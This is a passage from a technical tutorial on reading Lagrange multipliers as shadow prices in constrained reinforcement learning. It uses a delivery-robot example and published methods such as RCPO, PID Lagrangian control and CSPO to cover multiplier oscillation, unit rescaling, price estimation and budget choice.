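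The simplest remedy is to solve the problem again with a slightly larger and a slightly smaller budget. A designer who only needs the value of relaxing the budget can look for the smallest optimal multiplier. Luo and Pappas (2024), in *Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation of Multiple Markov Sources Under Constraints*, solve a CMDP that limits how often a transmitter sends updates. Their algorithm searches for the smallest multiplier whose best policy respects the limit. At a budget of 2, this rule would give the robot's designer a multiplier of 2, the price of relaxing. An algorithm that may return any optimal multiplier still gives an upper bound on the gain from relaxing. Gao (2019), in *Characterizing Shadow Price via Lagrangian Multiplier for Nonsmooth Problem*, proves this for convex objectives with kinks and recommends the smallest multiplier as the bound.

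### Budgets that overlap

In Strum's example, x₁ = 8 and x₂ = 24 would still be optimal if the manager removed the second limit, but the prices would change. An extra unit of the third resource is worth 0.5 with the second limit and 1.4 without it, because that limit blocks part of the improvement. As Gal notes, one therefore can't simply drop a redundant limit before calculating the prices of the others.

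Safety budgets can overlap in the same way. Suppose the building's safety office and its maintenance department each limit the robot to three bumps per trip, and each limit has its own multiplier. Both multiply the same slack, so the Lagrangian depends only on their sum:

L(π, λ₁, λ₂) = J_R(π) − (λ₁ + λ₂)(J_C(π) − 3)

Any two non-negative multipliers that add up to 2 are optimal, so a solver might return 1 and 1. Relaxing one limit alone gains nothing, even though a multiplier of 1 suggests a gain of 1 unit of reward per bump. The other limit still holds the robot to three bumps. Relaxing both together gains 2 per bump, and tightening either one loses 2 per bump. Each limit's shadow price is therefore 0 for relaxing it alone and 2 for tightening it.

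Ho gives a formula for joint changes. If the designer changes the two budgets in the proportions u₁ and u₂, the best return changes at the rate

min (λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂) over all optimal pairs of multipliers

For u = (1, 0), the minimum is 0, at λ₁ = 0 and λ₂ = 2. For u = (1, 1), the minimum is 2, and every optimal pair attains it. Relaxing both limits is therefore worth more than the sum of the two separate buying prices, and a designer who tested the limits one at a time would conclude that neither matters.

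A designer will usually notice an exact duplicate, but a near-duplicate may be harder to spot. If the two limits are 3 and 3.1, only the lower one binds. The multipliers are then unique, at 2 and 0, and both are correct for small changes. But raising the lower limit from 3 to 4 gains only 0.2 units of reward, because the other limit binds at 3.1.

The difference between buying and selling prices can be very large when many limits bind at once. Gal reports an example by Knolmayer in which a plan worth 20,000 uses up all four of its resources. For three of them, an extra unit adds nothing to the plan's value, but losing a unit reduces it by between 80 and about 133. A fully used budget can therefore have a buying price of zero, just as a budget with some left over always does.

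### Units and elasticities

A multiplier's size depends on the units of the cost and the reward. If the designer records the cost in tenths of a bump instead of whole bumps, λ* falls from 2 to 0.2. Doubling all the rewards would double λ*. The size of a multiplier alone therefore doesn't show how strict a budget is, and a larger multiplier on collisions than on energy doesn't mean that the collision limit matters more. To compare the two, the designer has to decide how many units of energy count as much as one collision.

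Discounting can change which route has the lower cost, as well as the units of cost. Suppose the robot receives its reward at the start of each trip, with γ = 0.9. The bumps on route B also come at the start, but those on route C come ten steps later. The discounted cost is 2 on route B but about 1.4 on route C, because each late bump counts as about 0.35. Route C now has the higher reward and the lower cost, although it still causes twice as many bumps. No conversion factor can turn the multiplier of a discounted budget into that of a per-trip budget here, because the two frontiers have different shapes. If harm matters equally whenever it occurs, the designer should count it without discounting.

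For differences that are only a matter of units, economists use elasticities, which compare percentage changes. The elasticity of the best return with respect to the budget is

ε = λ*d / V*(d)

At a budget of 3, the elasticity is 2 × 3 / 10 = 0.6, so a budget 1% larger raises the best return by about 0.6%. The elasticity is 1.8 at a budget of 1.5 and 0.12 at a budget of 6. At a corner, the elasticity has two values, like the price. At the corner at a budget of 2, it is 0.5 for relaxing the budget and 1.5 for tightening it. Rescaling the rewards or the costs doesn't change the elasticity.

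Unlike multipliers, elasticities depend on where the reward scale has its zero. If every trip earned a fixed bonus of 10, the robot's best return at a budget of 3 would be 20 and the elasticity would fall to 0.3, although the bonus changes neither the best policy nor the multiplier. When returns are negative, the elasticity has the wrong sign. This would happen in a pendulum task in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, for example, where the reward at each step lies between −16.27 and 0. Elasticities are most useful for comparing several budgets in the same task, or tasks in which a return of zero has a clear meaning.

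### When the environment changes

A price also depends on the rewards, costs and transition probabilities the designer used to calculate it. Altman and Shwartz (1991), in *Sensitivity of constrained Markov decision processes*, studied how the solution of a CMDP responds to small changes in these quantities and in the discount factor. They give conditions under which the optimal value changes continuously with the discount factor, and show that the optimal value and policy for long-run average costs are limits of the discounted ones as the discount factor approaches 1. One motive was to analyse adaptive policies, which estimate an unknown environment while acting in it. Altman and Gaitsgory (1993), in *Stability and singular perturbations in constrained Markov decision problems*, give further conditions for the optimal value and policy to be stable.

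The shadow price can jump even when the best return changes continuously, so near a corner a small error in a measured cost can make the price unreliable. Suppose the budget is 2 and the designer has measured the cost of route B with a small error. If the true cost is 1.99, the robot can take B on most trips and C on a few, for a best return of about 8.02 and a shadow price of about 1.99. If the true cost is 2.01, the robot must take A on a few trips, for a best return of about 7.94 and a shadow price of about 5.94. The best returns differ by only about 1%, but the second price is about three times the first.

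An old multiplier can still give a useful bound in a new situation. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity* considers changes in β, the probabilities of starting in each state. The solution of the dual linear program contains λ* and a number W(s) for each state s, which is an upper bound on the return minus λ* times the cost for any policy that starts there. If the probabilities change to β′ and the budget to d′, then

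V*(β′, d′) ≤ Σₛ β′(s)W(s) + λ*d′

This extends the supergradient inequality to new starting points without requiring the designer to solve the CMDP again. The paper tests the bound on 100 random CMDPs with 100 states each. Even for the starting distributions furthest from the original, the median gap between the bound and the true value was about 0.3%. The tests changed the starting distribution but not the budgets, so they don't show whether the bound stays close after a large change in budget.

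The old policy can exceed its limits under a new starting distribution even when the bound on the best return is good. The pendulum in the paper hangs partly in water and must stay upright within limits on torque and on time under water. When the pendulum usually starts near the top, the optimal policy can use a lot of torque in other positions, because the pendulum rarely reaches them and the limit applies only on average. From most other starting distributions, this policy exceeds the torque limit.

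### Choosing between tied policies

Even in a fixed environment, the right price may not produce the right behaviour. Routes B and C tie at λ = 2, so a robot that maximises r − 2c has no reason to mix them evenly. With one budget, a designer who knows both tied policies can calculate the mix from their costs. The share of trips on C must be (3 − 2)/(4 − 2) = 1/2. Luo and Pappas construct their optimal policy this way. They warn against using only the tied policy that respects the limit, because the two policies can behave quite differently. The robot would then take B on every trip, for a return of 8 instead of 10.

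*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes a task in which the optimal multipliers give no information about the policy. An agent moves between a central region and two outer ones. From the centre it must move to one of the outer regions, and from an outer region it can stay or return to the centre. The goal is to maximise time in the centre while spending at least a third of the time in each outer region. Choosing each available action with probability 1/2 is optimal, and it divides the time equally among the three regions.

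No choice of weights leads the agent to this policy. The agent earns 1 per step in the centre, λ₁ per step in the first outer region and λ₂ per step in the second. If both weights are below 1, the best policy returns to the centre whenever it can and spends half its time there. If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, the best policy stays in that outer region forever. Both policies break the requirements. The optimal multipliers are λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, but every step then earns the same reward, so every policy is optimal for the weighted problem.

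Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect such ties to be common because constrained problems often need randomised policies. If strong duality holds, a randomised optimal policy also maximises the Lagrangian at the weights λ*. Some deterministic policy does too, so at least two policies must tie. When only one policy maximises the Lagrangian at λ*, the price determines the behaviour.

Their solution is to make the multiplier part of the state that the agent observes. During training, the agent practises with many different values of λ and learns the best policy for each. The multiplier then keeps changing after training has ended. For the robot, the rule after each trip would be

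λ ← max(0, λ + η × (cost of the trip − 3))

where η is a small step size. Take η = 0.1 and suppose that λ is 1.95. The robot chooses C, which costs 4, and λ rises to 2.05. It then chooses B, which costs 2, and λ falls back to 1.95. The robot keeps alternating between C and B, for an average cost of 3 and an average return of 10, although it never learns a policy that mixes them.

As long as the multiplier stays above zero, its change is proportional to the total cost over budget so far, and a large enough total makes the robot switch to a lower-cost route. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that long-run average costs stay within every budget with probability one. The long-run average reward falls short of the optimum by at most ηB²/2, where B bounds how far the cost in any step can be from its budget. The proof requires Slater's condition, bounded costs and measurements that are correct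 on average. With the robot's numbers, B is 5 and the bound on the shortfall is 1.25, though the alternating pattern achieves the optimal reward.

They also tested the method on an agent moving in a square, which had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four respective regions. The agent met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps. The guarantee applies to long-run averages, so an agent can exceed its budget for a while before the multiplier corrects it. A designer also can't stop the updates at some moment and keep the current policy, because the robot would take route C on every trip with the multiplier frozen at 1.95 and route B on every trip at 2.05.

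## Can the multiplier from a training run be read as the price?

A designer with four known routes can find λ* by solving the dual problem on paper, but training a neural network gives the weight on cost that the algorithm was using when training stopped. This training multiplier equals λ* only if it has converged, the policy is close to the best one for that weight, and the reward and cost are still in their original units. Any of these conditions can fail even when the measured cost matches the budget.

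### Dual ascent

Most algorithms adjust the multiplier by dual ascent, the rule that Calvo-Fullana and colleagues keep running after training. After each batch of experience, the algorithm sets

λ ← [λ + η(J_C − d)]₊

where η is a step size and [·]₊ replaces negative values with zero. Between these updates, it improves the policy for the reward r − λc. The multiplier stops moving only when the cost equals the budget, or when λ is zero and the cost is within budget. (If no policy can meet the budget, it keeps rising.) If the policy at that point is also the best one for r − λc, then λ solves the dual problem. The update rule can't check this second condition, because it uses only the cost.

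Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, applied the rule to neural networks and proved a convergence result that later papers often cite. In their algorithm, a critic that estimates the penalised return learns fastest, the policy learns more slowly, and the multiplier changes slowest. The ratio of the multiplier's step size to the policy's must shrink to zero, so that the policy has time to adapt to each value of λ. The algorithm then converges to a fixed point that meets the budget, provided that gradient descent on the cost can't get stuck above the budget. But the fixed point is only a local optimum, so its multiplier need not be λ*.

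Slow updates also limit how far the multiplier can rise during a run. Tessler and colleagues trained six simulated robots to keep their average motor torque below 25%. The multiplier started at 0 with a step size of 0.0000005, and each run lasted a million steps. If the code records torque as a fraction, the robot can exceed the limit by at most 0.75, so even an update after every step couldn't raise λ above 0.375. If the shadow price were 1, the run would end long before the multiplier reached it.

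One of the six, a four-legged robot called Ant, finished training with a torque of 15.2% and a reward of about 1,030. Without a penalty, it used 36.7% torque and earned a reward of about 1,310. By complementary slackness, the best policy either uses the whole budget or earns as much reward as it would without a limit. The trained policy did neither, so the run had not solved the constrained problem, whatever its final multiplier was.

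### Why the multiplier oscillates

A small model of the robot shows how the multiplier can keep missing its target. Suppose the robot uses only routes B and C, and let x be the share of its trips on C. Its return is 8 + 4x and its cost is 2 + 2x. The penalised return therefore rises by 4 − 2λ for each unit of x, and the cost exceeds the budget of 3 by 2x − 1. With the same small step size a for both, the algorithm repeats two updates:

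x ← x + a(4 − 2λ)

λ ← λ + a(2x − 1)

The solution is x = 1/2 and λ = 2. If λ starts at 2 but x starts at 0.75, x and λ cycle about once every π/a updates when the steps are very small.

| Stage of the cycle | Share of trips on C | Cost | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.75 | 3.5 | 2 |
| One quarter | 0.5 | 3 | 2.25 |
| Halfway | 0.25 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Three quarters | 0.5 | 3 | 1.75 |

The multiplier is furthest from the price when the cost is exactly on budget, so a designer who stops training as soon as the robot meets its budget will read a multiplier of 2.25 or 1.75.

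Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, found such oscillations, or a slow recovery from overshooting, in most of the Safety Gym tasks they tried, in which simulated robots move among hazards. In their runs, too, the multiplier lagged the cost by a quarter of a cycle. They use control theory to explain that λ, apart from its floor at zero, is a running total of past overspending, so it keeps growing until the cost has fallen back to the budget, by which time it is too high. They add that λ can drift even if it starts at λ*, because the algorithm only partly optimises the policy between updates.

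Their analysis also shows what would stop the oscillation. For a problem that minimises f(x) subject to g(x) = 0, very small steps of both kinds, with α as the multiplier's learning rate, combine into the equation of an oscillator:

ẍ + Aẋ + αg(x)∇g = 0, where A = ∇²f + λ∇²g

Damping comes from the matrix A, which depends on the curvature of the objective and the constraint. The robot's return and cost are linear in x, so A is zero and the cycle never dies down. Return and cost are also linear in the occupancy measure of any CMDP, so gradient steps taken directly on that measure would not be damped either. Any damping in a real run must come from something else, such as the way the network represents the policy.

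A flat cost curve does not show that the multiplier has settled. When Stooke and colleagues raised the multiplier's learning rate to 0.1 on one task, the cost stopped oscillating, but the multiplier jumped between extremes and the return fell.

### The last value and the average

In the two-route model, λ averages exactly 2 over a full cycle, but about 2.16 over the first half, when it stays above 2. Averaging therefore removes the oscillation only if it covers whole cycles, or so many cycles that a partial one hardly matters.

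For dual ascent in its ideal form, with the best policy at every step, averaging also has a guarantee. The slack of the best policy is a slope of the dual function g, so one update changes the squared distance to λ* as follows:

(λₖ₊₁ − λ*)² ≤ (λₖ − λ*)² − 2η[g(λₖ) − g(λ*)] + η²(J_C(πₖ) − d)²

Add up these inequalities over K updates and divide by 2ηK. If the cost is never further than B from the budget, then the average of g(λₖ) exceeds the minimum g(λ*) by at most

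(λ₀ − λ*)²/(2ηK) + ηB²/2

Because g is convex, its value at the average multiplier is no larger than the average of its values at the individual multipliers. With many updates and a small step size, the average multiplier therefore nearly solves the dual problem. At a corner of the frontier, the average can end up anywhere in the range of optimal multipliers.

With λ₀ = 0 and η = 0.1, the robot with all four routes takes D on its first trip, at a cost of 8, and every later trip costs 4 or 2. Using these costs in place of B gives a bound of about 0.07 after 1,000 trips. Near λ = 2, the dual function rises by 1 for each unit that λ moves away from 2, so the average multiplier is within 0.07 of the price, although the latest value keeps alternating around 2 forever.

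This guarantee carries over only in part to neural networks, because a network's policy is rarely the best one for the current λ. Paternain and colleagues prove a related bound on the dual value that training reaches with networks, but they don't analyse the averaged multiplier. Averaging can cancel an oscillation but can't correct a policy that is consistently too cautious or too risky.

### Proportional and derivative terms

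Stooke and colleagues reduce the oscillation by adding two terms to the multiplier. The method is PID control, which engineers use in devices such as thermostats. At each update the algorithm calculates the current overspending Δ = J_C − d, its running total I, which never goes below zero, and the rise in cost since the previous measurement, ∂, which counts as zero if the cost fell. It then sets

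λ = [K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂]₊

The designer chooses the three constants. With K_P and K_D at zero, the rule is dual ascent. The proportional term, K_P Δ, adds damping because it shrinks as soon as the robot's cost falls towards 3, while the running total is still growing. The derivative term, K_D ∂, raises the penalty while the cost is climbing, even if the cost is still below the budget.

The proportional and derivative terms don't measure what extra budget is worth. Suppose the robot's cost is 3.5 and the integral part, K_I I, is 2. With K_P = 1 the algorithm applies a weight of 2.5, and with K_P = 0.25 it applies 2.125. The shadow price is 2 in both cases, because it depends on the routes and the budget, not on the controller's tuning. Once the cost stays at the budget, Δ and ∂ are both zero, and the integral part alone must equal λ*.

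Measurement noise lowers the integral part. Random errors in Δ cancel out over time, but ∂ is never negative, so noise gives it a positive average. Because the policy responds to the total weight, the integral part settles lower to compensate. If the derivative term averaged 0.3, the robot's integral part would settle near 1.7. In a noisy run, averaging the total weight applied is therefore safer than reading the integral part alone.

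### Starting values and learning rates

Dual ascent also needs a starting value and a learning rate for the multiplier. Ideally, neither would affect the final result. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, tested this for their own algorithm and for PPO-Lag, which combines dual ascent with the popular learning algorithm PPO. CSPO keeps the ordinary multiplier but adds a correction whenever the cost is over budget, so that the policy faces the weight

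λ_eff = λ + αw[J_C − d]₊

Here w is roughly one over the squared length of the cost gradient, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction. The logged λ understates the weight on cost in the policy update during violations, so a price estimate should average λ_eff instead.

With starting values from 0.001 to 0.05, CSPO reached similar final returns and costs. With a starting value of 0.1, it earned lower returns and persistently left some of the budget unused. PPO-Lag was much more sensitive. High starting values often made it too cautious, and low ones could lead to long violations or oscillating costs. Changing the learning rate mostly affected early training in CSPO, but in PPO-Lag it also made the oscillations larger. Belouadah and colleagues describe these effects on returns and costs but don't compare the final multipliers.

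The paper's standard learning rate for the multiplier is 0.035, and a run contains 500 updates. At that rate, with one unit of slack, a multiplier of 0.1 falls to zero in three updates. If this experiment used the standard rate, a slow multiplier can't explain why the budget stayed unused for so long. More probably, the early penalty made the policy cautious, and it stayed that way. A multiplier of zero at the end of such a run would suggest that the budget is worth nothing, even though a better policy could have used it.

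### Undoing the scaling

Training code often rescales rewards, costs or gradients to keep learning stable. To recover the price, write the direction in which the algorithm changes the policy as a multiple of

∇J_R − (weight) × ∇J_C

with both gradients in original units. When training has converged, this weight is the estimate of the price, whatever number the code logs as λ.

| What the code does | Weight in original units |
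|---|---|
| Divides the whole objective by 1 + λ | λ |
| Multiplies each cost by a constant k | λk |
| Multiplies the cost gradient by β | λβ |
| Divides reward advantages by their standard deviation σ_R | λσ_R |
| Divides reward and cost advantages by σ_R and σ_C | λσ_R/σ_C |

The first row is harmless because it changes only the step size. Stooke and colleagues divide by 1 + λ, as does the code in *Lagrangian Methods*, the guide from OmniSafe, an open-source library of safe learning algorithms. Some logs record u = λ/(1 + λ) instead of λ. The multiplier is then λ = u/(1 − u), so a logged value of 2/3 means a multiplier of 2. The second row matters more because scaling the costs can change the price. Stooke and colleagues list a cost scaling of 1/10. If the multiplier applies to these scaled costs, the price per original unit of cost is λ/10.

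Stooke and colleagues also tested whether the training multiplier grows in proportion to the rewards, as λ* does. They trained a simple robot with rewards at 0.1, 1 and 10 times their normal size, and the multipliers differed by roughly the same factors. With the largest rewards, however, λ had not reached its full value by the end of the run. The training multiplier can therefore behave as a shadow price should, but a larger multiplier takes longer to reach from zero.

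To make one setting work at every scale, they multiply the cost gradient by the ratio of the gradients' lengths:

β = ‖∇J_R‖ / ‖∇J_C‖

Training then followed nearly the same course at all three reward scales, but the logged multiplier no longer measured the price. Suppose the policy has converged and both gradients are nonzero. The reward and cost terms in the update must then cancel, so ∇J_R = λβ∇J_C. Taking lengths gives ‖∇J_R‖ = λβ‖∇J_C‖ = λ‖∇J_R‖, and hence λ = 1. The logged value is 1 whatever the price, and the price equals β. For the robot mixing B and C, the reward and cost gradients with respect to x are 4 and 2, so β = 2.

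In practice, the product λβ is better to use than β alone. The balance fixes the product even if noise distorts the estimated lengths, because λ adjusts to compensate. Both numbers change during training, so the designer should multiply them at each update and then average the products.

Advantages need a similar correction. An advantage is an estimate of how much better an action is than the policy's average from the same state, and algorithms such as PPO increase the probability of actions with high advantages. OmniSafe's standardisation option for rewards subtracts the mean from the reward advantages and divides them by their standard deviation, σ_R. The corresponding option for costs only subtracts the mean, although the code comments describe it as the same trick. The weight on cost in original units is therefore λσ_R. In the robot's even mix of B and C, the reward advantages are −2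 and 2, with a standard deviation of 2. After standardisation they are −1 and 1, which equal the centred cost advantages. The two terms therefore balance at λ = 1, and multiplying by σ_R recovers the price of 2.

Both switches are off by default in OmniSafe's basic buffer, the component that stores experience, so a designer has to look up the setting for the algorithm in use. The library recalculates σ_R for every batch. If the rewards become more consistent during training, σ_R falls and the logged λ must rise to keep the same balance between reward and cost, even though the price hasn't changed.

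Discounting creates a mismatch that no factor can correct. Tessler and colleagues update the multiplier using the designer's original limit, such as an average over the run, but train the policy with discounted penalties. Stooke and colleagues also compare undiscounted costs with the budget but train with γ = 0.99. The effect may usually be small, but it can be large when harm comes late. In the robot example with γ = 0.9, if the bumps come late on route C and at the start on every other route, the policy prefers C to B at any λ. The undiscounted cost stays at 4, above the budget, so λ climbs until the policy no longer prefers C to A, at λ of about 25. The robot then meets its budget with a mix of A and C that returns 8.7 instead of 10, and λ settles at more than twelve times the true price of 2.

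### Policies that a network can't represent

The derivation of the shadow price allows any policy, but a network can represent only some of them. Paternain and colleagues measure this limitation by ε. For any policy, the network can represent another whose action probabilities in each state differ from the original's by at most ε, summed over actions. These differences accumulate because a different action leads to different later states, but Paternain and colleagues show that the two policies' occupancy measures differ by at most ε/(1 − γ).

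Their Theorem 2 turns this into a bound on reward. Let P* be the best return within the budget and D_θ* the solution of the dual problem when only the network's policies are available. Then

P* ≥ D_θ* ≥ P* − (B_r0 + ‖λ*_ε‖₁B_r) × ε/(1 − γ)

B_r0 and B_r are the largest possible sizes of the reward and the costs at one step, and ‖λ*_ε‖₁ is the sum of the optimal multipliers after tightening every budget by B_r ε/(1 − γ). The published formula suits returns and costs expressed as per-step averages, which are the discounted totals multiplied by 1 − γ. For the discounted totals themselves, the paper's bound on occupancy measures gives another factor of 1/(1 − γ).

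The price appears in the bound because a network that imitates the best policy may exceed the budget. To be sure of staying within it, the network has to imitate a policy that leaves a margin of B_r ε/(1 − γ), and by the supergradient inequality each unit of that margin lowers the reward by at most λ*_ε. Suppose γ = 0.99, ε = 0.0001 and both constants are 1. The loss per step is then at most 0.03 with a multiplier of 2, but could be as much as 0.51 with a multiplier of 50, and the reward per step can't exceed 1. A high price therefore magnifies the effect of small representation errors. At a corner, the higher of the two prices applies, because the margin tightens the budget.

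In a small test, an agent had to reach a goal across one of two bridges and avoid the unsafe one with 99% probability. When Paternain and colleagues grouped the grid squares more coarsely, the policy could distinguish fewer positions and the duality gap grew. With the coarsest grouping, the agent learned no successful policy. They caution that many networks in use are far from universal, because they output only the mean of a distribution over actions and sometimes its variance. A policy that draws its actions from a single bell curve can't steer left of a pillar half the time and right of it the other half without often steering into it. A robot whose best policy mixes two distinct manoeuvres may therefore face a duality gap, in which case λ* is no longer a shadow price.

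### When the policy is only locally optimal

Even if a network can represent the best policy, training may not find it. Paternain and colleagues assume that, for every λ, training finds a policy whose Lagrangian is within δ of the highest possible value. Updates based on the measured slack then still move the multiplier in roughly the right direction. They prove in Theorem 3 that, after at most (λ₀ − λ_θ*)²/(2ηε′) updates, the dual value exceeds P* by no more than δ + ε′ plus a term proportional to the step size. Here λ_θ* is the network's optimal multiplier and ε′ is a chosen accuracy.

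The multiplier can be far off even when the dual value is nearly correct. Suppose the robot's dual value is within 0.1 of its minimum. At a budget of 3, λ must then lie between 1.9 and 2.1. At a budget of 2.1, it can be anywhere from about 1.95 to 3, and at the corner at 2, anywhere from 1.95 to 6.1. The dual function is almost flat when one policy costs nearly the whole budget, so the error in λ can be large even when δ is small.

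Real runs can also miss the true price by far more than a small δ. If the robot never discovers route C, it meets a budget of 3 by mixing B and D, and its multiplier settles at 5/6, or about 0.83. If it discovers C but never B, it mixes A and C, and the multiplier settles at 10/3, or about 3.33. A designer who read the multiplier as the price would value extra budget at less than half the true price in the first case and well over the true price in the second. The curves of cost and λ would show nothing wrong in either case.

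Benchmark results suggest that such misses are common. Belouadah and colleagues trained several algorithms on the same tasks with a cost budget of 25. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, PPO-Lag achieved a return of about 1,840 at a cost of 24.6, and the PID method achieved about 2,800 at a cost of 24.2. On PointGoal, where a simple robot seeks a target among hazards, PPO-Lag achieved 21.8 at a cost of 22.0, and the PID method achieved only 6.4 at a cost of 25.1. On each task, at least one of the two algorithms finished far below the frontier, so there is no reason to expect its multiplier to equal the frontier's slope.

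### Estimating a price from training runs

A designer who wants a price can combine the multiplier with a direct measurement of the slope.

1. Record the total weight applied to the cost at every update, including any proportional, derivative or CSPO correction, and convert it to original units with the factors for that update.
2. Discard the early part of training and average the rest over many oscillations. Check that the average cost over the same period is close to the budget, unless the weight is zero.
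3. Retrain with a slightly smaller and a slightly larger budget, using several random seeds for each.
4. Divide the difference in average return by the difference in average cost, and compare the result with the average weight and with the variation between seeds.

Only part of this procedure has direct support. The conversions follow algebraically from the published update rules and code. The averaging step is inferred from dual ascent theory, which assumes exact best policies, and none of these papers tests it on neural networks. The comparison with retrained agents is also an inference, based on λ* being the slope of the frontier.

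The second step depends on how many oscillations the average covers. In 500-epoch runs on HalfCheetah, Belouadah and colleagues found that PPO-Lag took about 26 epochs on average to end a violation. If it stays under budget for as long each time, the final 100 epochs contain only about two cycles, and an average over them could still be noticeably off.

For the third step, the two budgets should be far enough apart to produce a measurable difference in return but close enough to stay on one straight piece of the frontier. With budgets of 2.5 and 3.5, the robot's best returns are 9 and 11, so the slope is 2. With budgets of 1.5 and 4.5, the best returns are 5 and 12.125, so the slope is about 2.4.

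Seed noise can easily be larger than the slope of return against budget. PPO-Lag's return of 21.8 on PointGoal averages five seeds and has a 95% interval of about ±2.4. If agents trained at budgets of 22.5 and 27.5 varied as much, the difference between their average returns would have an interval of about ±3.4, or ±0.67 per unit of cost. The price is probably no higher than about 1. The best return in the comparison was 23.8, and if a robot can get zero return at zero cost, then by concavity the slope at a budget of 25 can't exceed the best return divided by 25. Five seeds of PPO-Lag could therefore barely distinguish the highest plausible price from zero. CSPO's narrower interval of ±0.75 would reduce the uncertainty to about ±0.21, and four times as many seeds would roughly halve that.

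If the average weight and the measured slope differ by more than the noise, the slope is the better guide because it directly measures what the designer wants to know. If they agree, the result may still hold only for that training method. The robot that never finds route C gains 0.83 per unit of extra budget, which matches its multiplier, and only a different algorithm or broader exploration would reveal that each extra unit could add 2.

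## How can the price help to choose a budget?

A shadow price measures how much reward extra budget would bring. To decide whether that reward is worth the extra harm, a designer also needs a second number, w, the reward they would give up to avoid one unit of cost. If the building manager would give up one unit of reward to prevent one bump, w = 1.

### The willingness-to-pay rule

The best budget maximises V*(d) − wd, the best return minus the value of the harm. A small increase in the budget adds λ* to the first term and w to the second for each unit. The designer should therefore raise the budget while the price is above w and lower it while the price is below w. More exactly, d is the best budget if no other budget d′ does better:

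V*(d′) − wd′ ≤ V*(d) − wd

Moving wd′ to the right side gives V*(d′) ≤ V*(d) + w(d′ − d), so w is a supergradient of V* at d.

With w = 1 and a budget of 3, the robot's price of 2 is above w, so the manager should relax the budget. At a budget of 4, the next unit would raise the return by only 0.25, which is below w, so the manager should stop there. The return minus the harm is 7 at a budget of 3, 8 at a budget of 4 and 7.25 at a budget of 5.

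| Reward the manager would give up per bump (w) | Best budget |
|---|---|
| above 6 | 1 |
| 2 to 6 | 2 |
| 0.25 to 2 | 4 |
| 0 to 0.25 | 8 |

The best budget is a corner of the frontier unless w equals one of the frontier's slopes, so a rough value of w is often enough. A manager who can't decide whether a bump is worth 0.5 or 1.5 should choose a budget of 4 either way. The best budget drops from 4 to 2 as w rises past 2, but choosing the wrong one of these near w = 2 loses little. If w is 2.1, a budget of 4 gives 12 − 8.4 = 3.6 and the best budget of 2 gives 8 − 4.2 = 3.8.

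The rule can also be used in reverse, to infer w from a budget. A manager who sets a budget of 3 is acting as if w were 2, and one who sets a budget of 2 is acting as if w were between 2 and 6. If the second manager also thinks avoiding a bump is worth only 0.5, either the budget or the estimate is wrong. People who find it hard to state w directly may find it easier to judge whether an implied value looks reasonable.

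The rule only compares budgets with one another. With w = 5, the best budget is 2, but each trip on route B then earns 8 and causes harm worth 10, so the manager would do better to leave the robot parked. If each additional bump does more harm than the last, the designer should compare the price with the harm of the next bump. The resilient method of Ding and colleagues automates this comparison.

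### One budget for many users

Suppose two robots work in the building and the manager limits their bumps to 6 in total. They have the same routes, but the second robot's deliveries are worth half as much, so its routes earn 1, 4, 6 and 6.5. If each robot gets a budget of 3, they return 10 and 5. The first robot's price is 2 and the second's is 1, so moving one unit of budget from the second to the first raises the first robot's return by 2 and lowers the second's by 1. The total return rises from 15 to 16.

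Such a move raises the total whenever the two prices differ, so the prices must be equal at the best split. At corners, the ranges of prices only need to overlap. After the move, the first robot has a budget of 4, with prices from 0.25 to 2, and the second has a budget of 2, with prices from 1 to 3. Both ranges include the prices from 1 to 2, so this split is the best.

*Budget Allocation using Weakly Coupled, Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Boutilier and Lu, 2016) uses this principle to divide an advertising budget among customers. The method first calculates each customer's best value for every possible budget, working backwards from the last step. It then starts every customer at zero and repeatedly gives the next piece of budget to whoever would gain most per unit, until the money runs out. In the two-robot example, each robot needs one unit to run at all, and the remaining four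 units go to pieces that gain 6, 3 and 2 per unit. Concavity makes this greedy method optimal because each customer's most valuable piece always comes first. At most one customer receives only part of a piece, so at most one needs a random mix of two budgets.

A frontier can have far more pieces than a designer needs. In a model of an online shopper with 15 states, the exact frontiers had about 3,000 pieces per state on average. Boutilier and Lu removed corners where the slope barely changed and solved only the last five of 50 steps exactly. These changes reduced the average to about 480 pieces and the computing time from 1,055 seconds to 29, with a maximum relative error of 2.3%.

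They then spread 1,000 simulated customers evenly over 12 states and compared the greedy split with equal budgets. The greedy split gave 8% to 13% more value, depending on the total budget. In models built from a real advertiser's data, where ads had little influence on behaviour, the improvement was at most about 6.5%.

When all 1,000 customers started in the same state, the curve of total value against total budget flattened quickly. The slopes below are calculated from the published values, which are net of the money spent.

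| Total budget | Expected value | Extra value per extra unit since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8,210 | – |
| 2,000 | 10,905 | 2.7 |
| 5,000 | 15,692 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 18,110 | 0.5 |

An advertiser who could earn a net return of 1 per unit elsewhere should spend between 2,000 and 10,000 on these customers.

A shared price can also be found without calculating any frontiers. With a total budget B, the Lagrangian separates into one term per user:

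L = λB + Σᵢ [J_R(πᵢ) − λJ_C(πᵢ)]

For a fixed λ, each user's policy can therefore be optimised separately. *Model-based Constrained MDP for Budget Allocation in Sequential Incentive Marketing* (Xiao, Lv et al., 2019) applies this to a campaign by the payment service Alipay, which sent users coupons of different values over several days. Alipay wanted users to use the coupons as much as possible within one global budget. It had to estimate the spending from past data before the launch because it couldn't take back coupons that users had already spent.

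Their Theorem 3.1 proves that spending never rises when λ rises. Let π_a be the best policy at λ_a and π_b the best policy at a lower value, λ_b. Each does at least as well as the other at its own multiplier:

J_R(π_a) − λ_aJ_C(π_a) ≥ J_R(π_b) − λ_aJ_C(π_b)

J_R(π_b) − λ_bJ_C(π_b) ≥ J_R(π_a) − λ_bJ_C(π_a)

Adding the two lines cancels the returns and leaves (λ_a − λ_b)(J_C(π_a) − J_C(π_b)) ≤ 0. Since λ_a is larger, π_a can't cost more.

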